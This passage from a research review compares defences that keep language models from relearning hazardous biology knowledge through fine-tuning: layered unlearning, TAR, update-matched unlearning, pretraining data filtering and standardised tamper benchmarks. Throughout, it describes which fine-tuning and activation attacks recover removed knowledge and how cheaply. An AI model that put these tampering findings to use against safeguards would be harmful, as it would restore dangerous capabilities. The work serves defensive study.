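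To test the idea, they divided the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearned them in stages. The first stage removes A while preserving B and C, the second removes A and B while preserving C, and the third removes all three. Each stage should add a different suppressor. Retraining on B would then disable the suppressors from the second and third stages but leave the first, which covers only A.

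In a toy classification task, retraining on the second of two parts brought accuracy on the first back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Layered RMU gave the same one-way protection on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. Retraining on subset B restored knowledge of subset C but not of subset A, though an attacker with examples from A could still recover much of B and C.

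The protection was also weaker when the attacker trained on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions. When the attacker trained on later parts of the forget set, using raw text raised recovery of the earlier parts by 10% on average for layered RMU, compared with 5% for plain RMU. The experiment supports the idea of a shared suppressor, but the defence relies on the attacker having the wrong part of the forget set. Qian and colleagues didn't test RMU-LAT.

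### Rehearsing fine-tuning during training

TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed, includes simulated fine-tuning attacks in training. In each round, an attack produces a weight change Δ. In simplified form, training then lowers

harm after the attack, measured at *θ* + Δ, + *λ* × loss on ordinary text, measured at *θ*

where *θ* is the model's current weights and *λ* sets the importance of ordinary abilities. This corrects the mismatch in LAT, because the adversary changes the weights.

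In Che's comparison, the TAR model resisted tampering far better than the RMU-LAT model but could barely hold a conversation. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, later found similar damage in a TAR model that its developers had released. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to train.

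The damage makes TAR's resistance hard to interpret. A model that has become bad at learning anything will also be slow to relearn hazardous biology. TAR's loss on ordinary text can't detect this, because it measures the model before the simulated attack. Li, Tao and colleagues tried to correct the problem with update-matched unlearning, which starts from an already unlearned model:

1. Make a copy of the model, retrain it on forgotten material and record the weight change Δ.
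2. Add Δ both to the model in training and to a frozen reference copy of the unlearned model.
3. Train the first model to keep failing on the forgotten material but to match the updated reference on ordinary text.
4. After several rounds, choose the saved version that learns a new task best.

Suppose Δ raises the probability of a correct answer to a harmless question from 0.4 to 0.6. A reference that includes Δ also gives 0.6, so it does not penalise this improvement, whereas a reference without Δ would pull the model back towards 0.4.

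The choice of reference mattered in an experiment with gradient difference on TOFU. With the old reference, the model scored 23.9 after the attack and reached 78.9% accuracy when fine-tuned to classify news. With the matched reference, it scored 25.0 and reached 85.2%. The two models looked almost equally resistant to relearning, but the one with the old reference had become worse at learning in general.

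Adding the method to RMU lowered the score after the same attack from 88.0 to 52.3 on TOFU, and from 52.6% to 15.8% on facts about real people. It also reduced recovery on WMDP in Llama-3.2-3B, while slightly reducing retained knowledge and general ability. Li, Tao and colleagues present the WMDP result as a chart without exact scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

These results support the view that a defence against fine-tuning should simulate changes to the weights during training. But the attacks were modest. On TOFU, they used at most 30% of a forget set of 40 questions, and TOFU was the only benchmark on which the researchers tested attacks that change all the weights. The method takes little compute, and a TOFU run with another base method took 0.55 hours on one graphics processor. No one has compared the method with RMU-LAT, and 52.3 is still a large recovery.

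### Filtering text before training

If fine-tuning uncovers knowledge that unlearning left behind, a model that never had the knowledge should resist fine-tuning much longer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the filtered models described earlier.

Both filters flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The milder one used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents it judged harmless in the final stage of training. In a test, the term list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but about half the documents it flagged were harmless.

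The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The attacks that broke RMU-LAT were much shorter and used far less text. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences could. By their count, the first test of RMU-LAT used 20 steps, and TAR's developers had tested up to 500.

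Their post-training comparison used representation rerouting, with and without LAT, rather than RMU or RMU-LAT. The two versions performed similarly overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Both failed under fine-tuning much sooner than the filtered models did. Against attacks on activations, however, rerouting with LAT beat filtering on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better when the model scored each answer without seeing the others. This roughly fits the explanation based on weights and activations, though much of the resistance may come from rerouting itself rather than LAT.

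Combining filtering with rerouting gave the best protection across the attacks. The combination helped against prompts containing worked examples and against attacks on activations, but added little, if anything, against fine-tuning. A model that filtering has kept from learning hazardous biology can still answer questions about a biology abstract placed in its prompt, but rerouting impaired this ability. An attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination, including those with LAT.

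The unfiltered model in this experiment was itself weak. On 868 questions that are harder to guess from the answer choices, it scored 43.2%, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 34% for the filtered models. The experiment shows that filtering slows the learning of hazardous biology in a small model, but a more capable model might learn it from less text.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. But it can't repair an existing model. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000, and retraining a leading model would cost far more.

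### What standardised tests show

Developers often test their own defences against attacks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including released models trained with LAT and TAR. They tuned each attack separately for each model over 40 trials and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

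The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as high as 0.88, and TAR lowered that maximum by 0.12. The researchers found partial improvements only for TAR and a variant of representation rerouting, so LAT gave no clear protection.

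On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuning on harmful examples was generally more effective than an embedding-space attack. LAT therefore trains a model against something close to the weaker of the two attacks. But this comparison concerns refusal. The LAT model hadn't unlearned anything, and the researchers didn't test WMDP knowledge or filtered models.

They also showed that a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When they limited the attack to a short run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of Booster and TAR in that experiment had a final harm score of 0.82 or higher.

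### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A company that hosts its model can combine RMU-LAT with later defences. It can screen the data customers upload for fine-tuning, add safety training during fine-tuning and repair the model afterwards. Attackers can disguise harmful training data as harmless, so screening isn't enough by itself, and it still matters that the company can repeat the unlearning before deployment.

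An attacker who has downloaded the weights chooses the data, the length of training and the number of attempts. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. A short run is enough to undo RMU-LAT, but an attacker with a filtered model also needs a large collection of high-quality hazardous text, which may be harder to get than computing power.

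Filtering also works differently for hosted and downloaded models. A hosting company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library of sensitive biology and give access only to vetted researchers. Someone with a downloaded copy can connect it to any documents they have, although they may gain less from the model's help if they have already found the dangerous ones.
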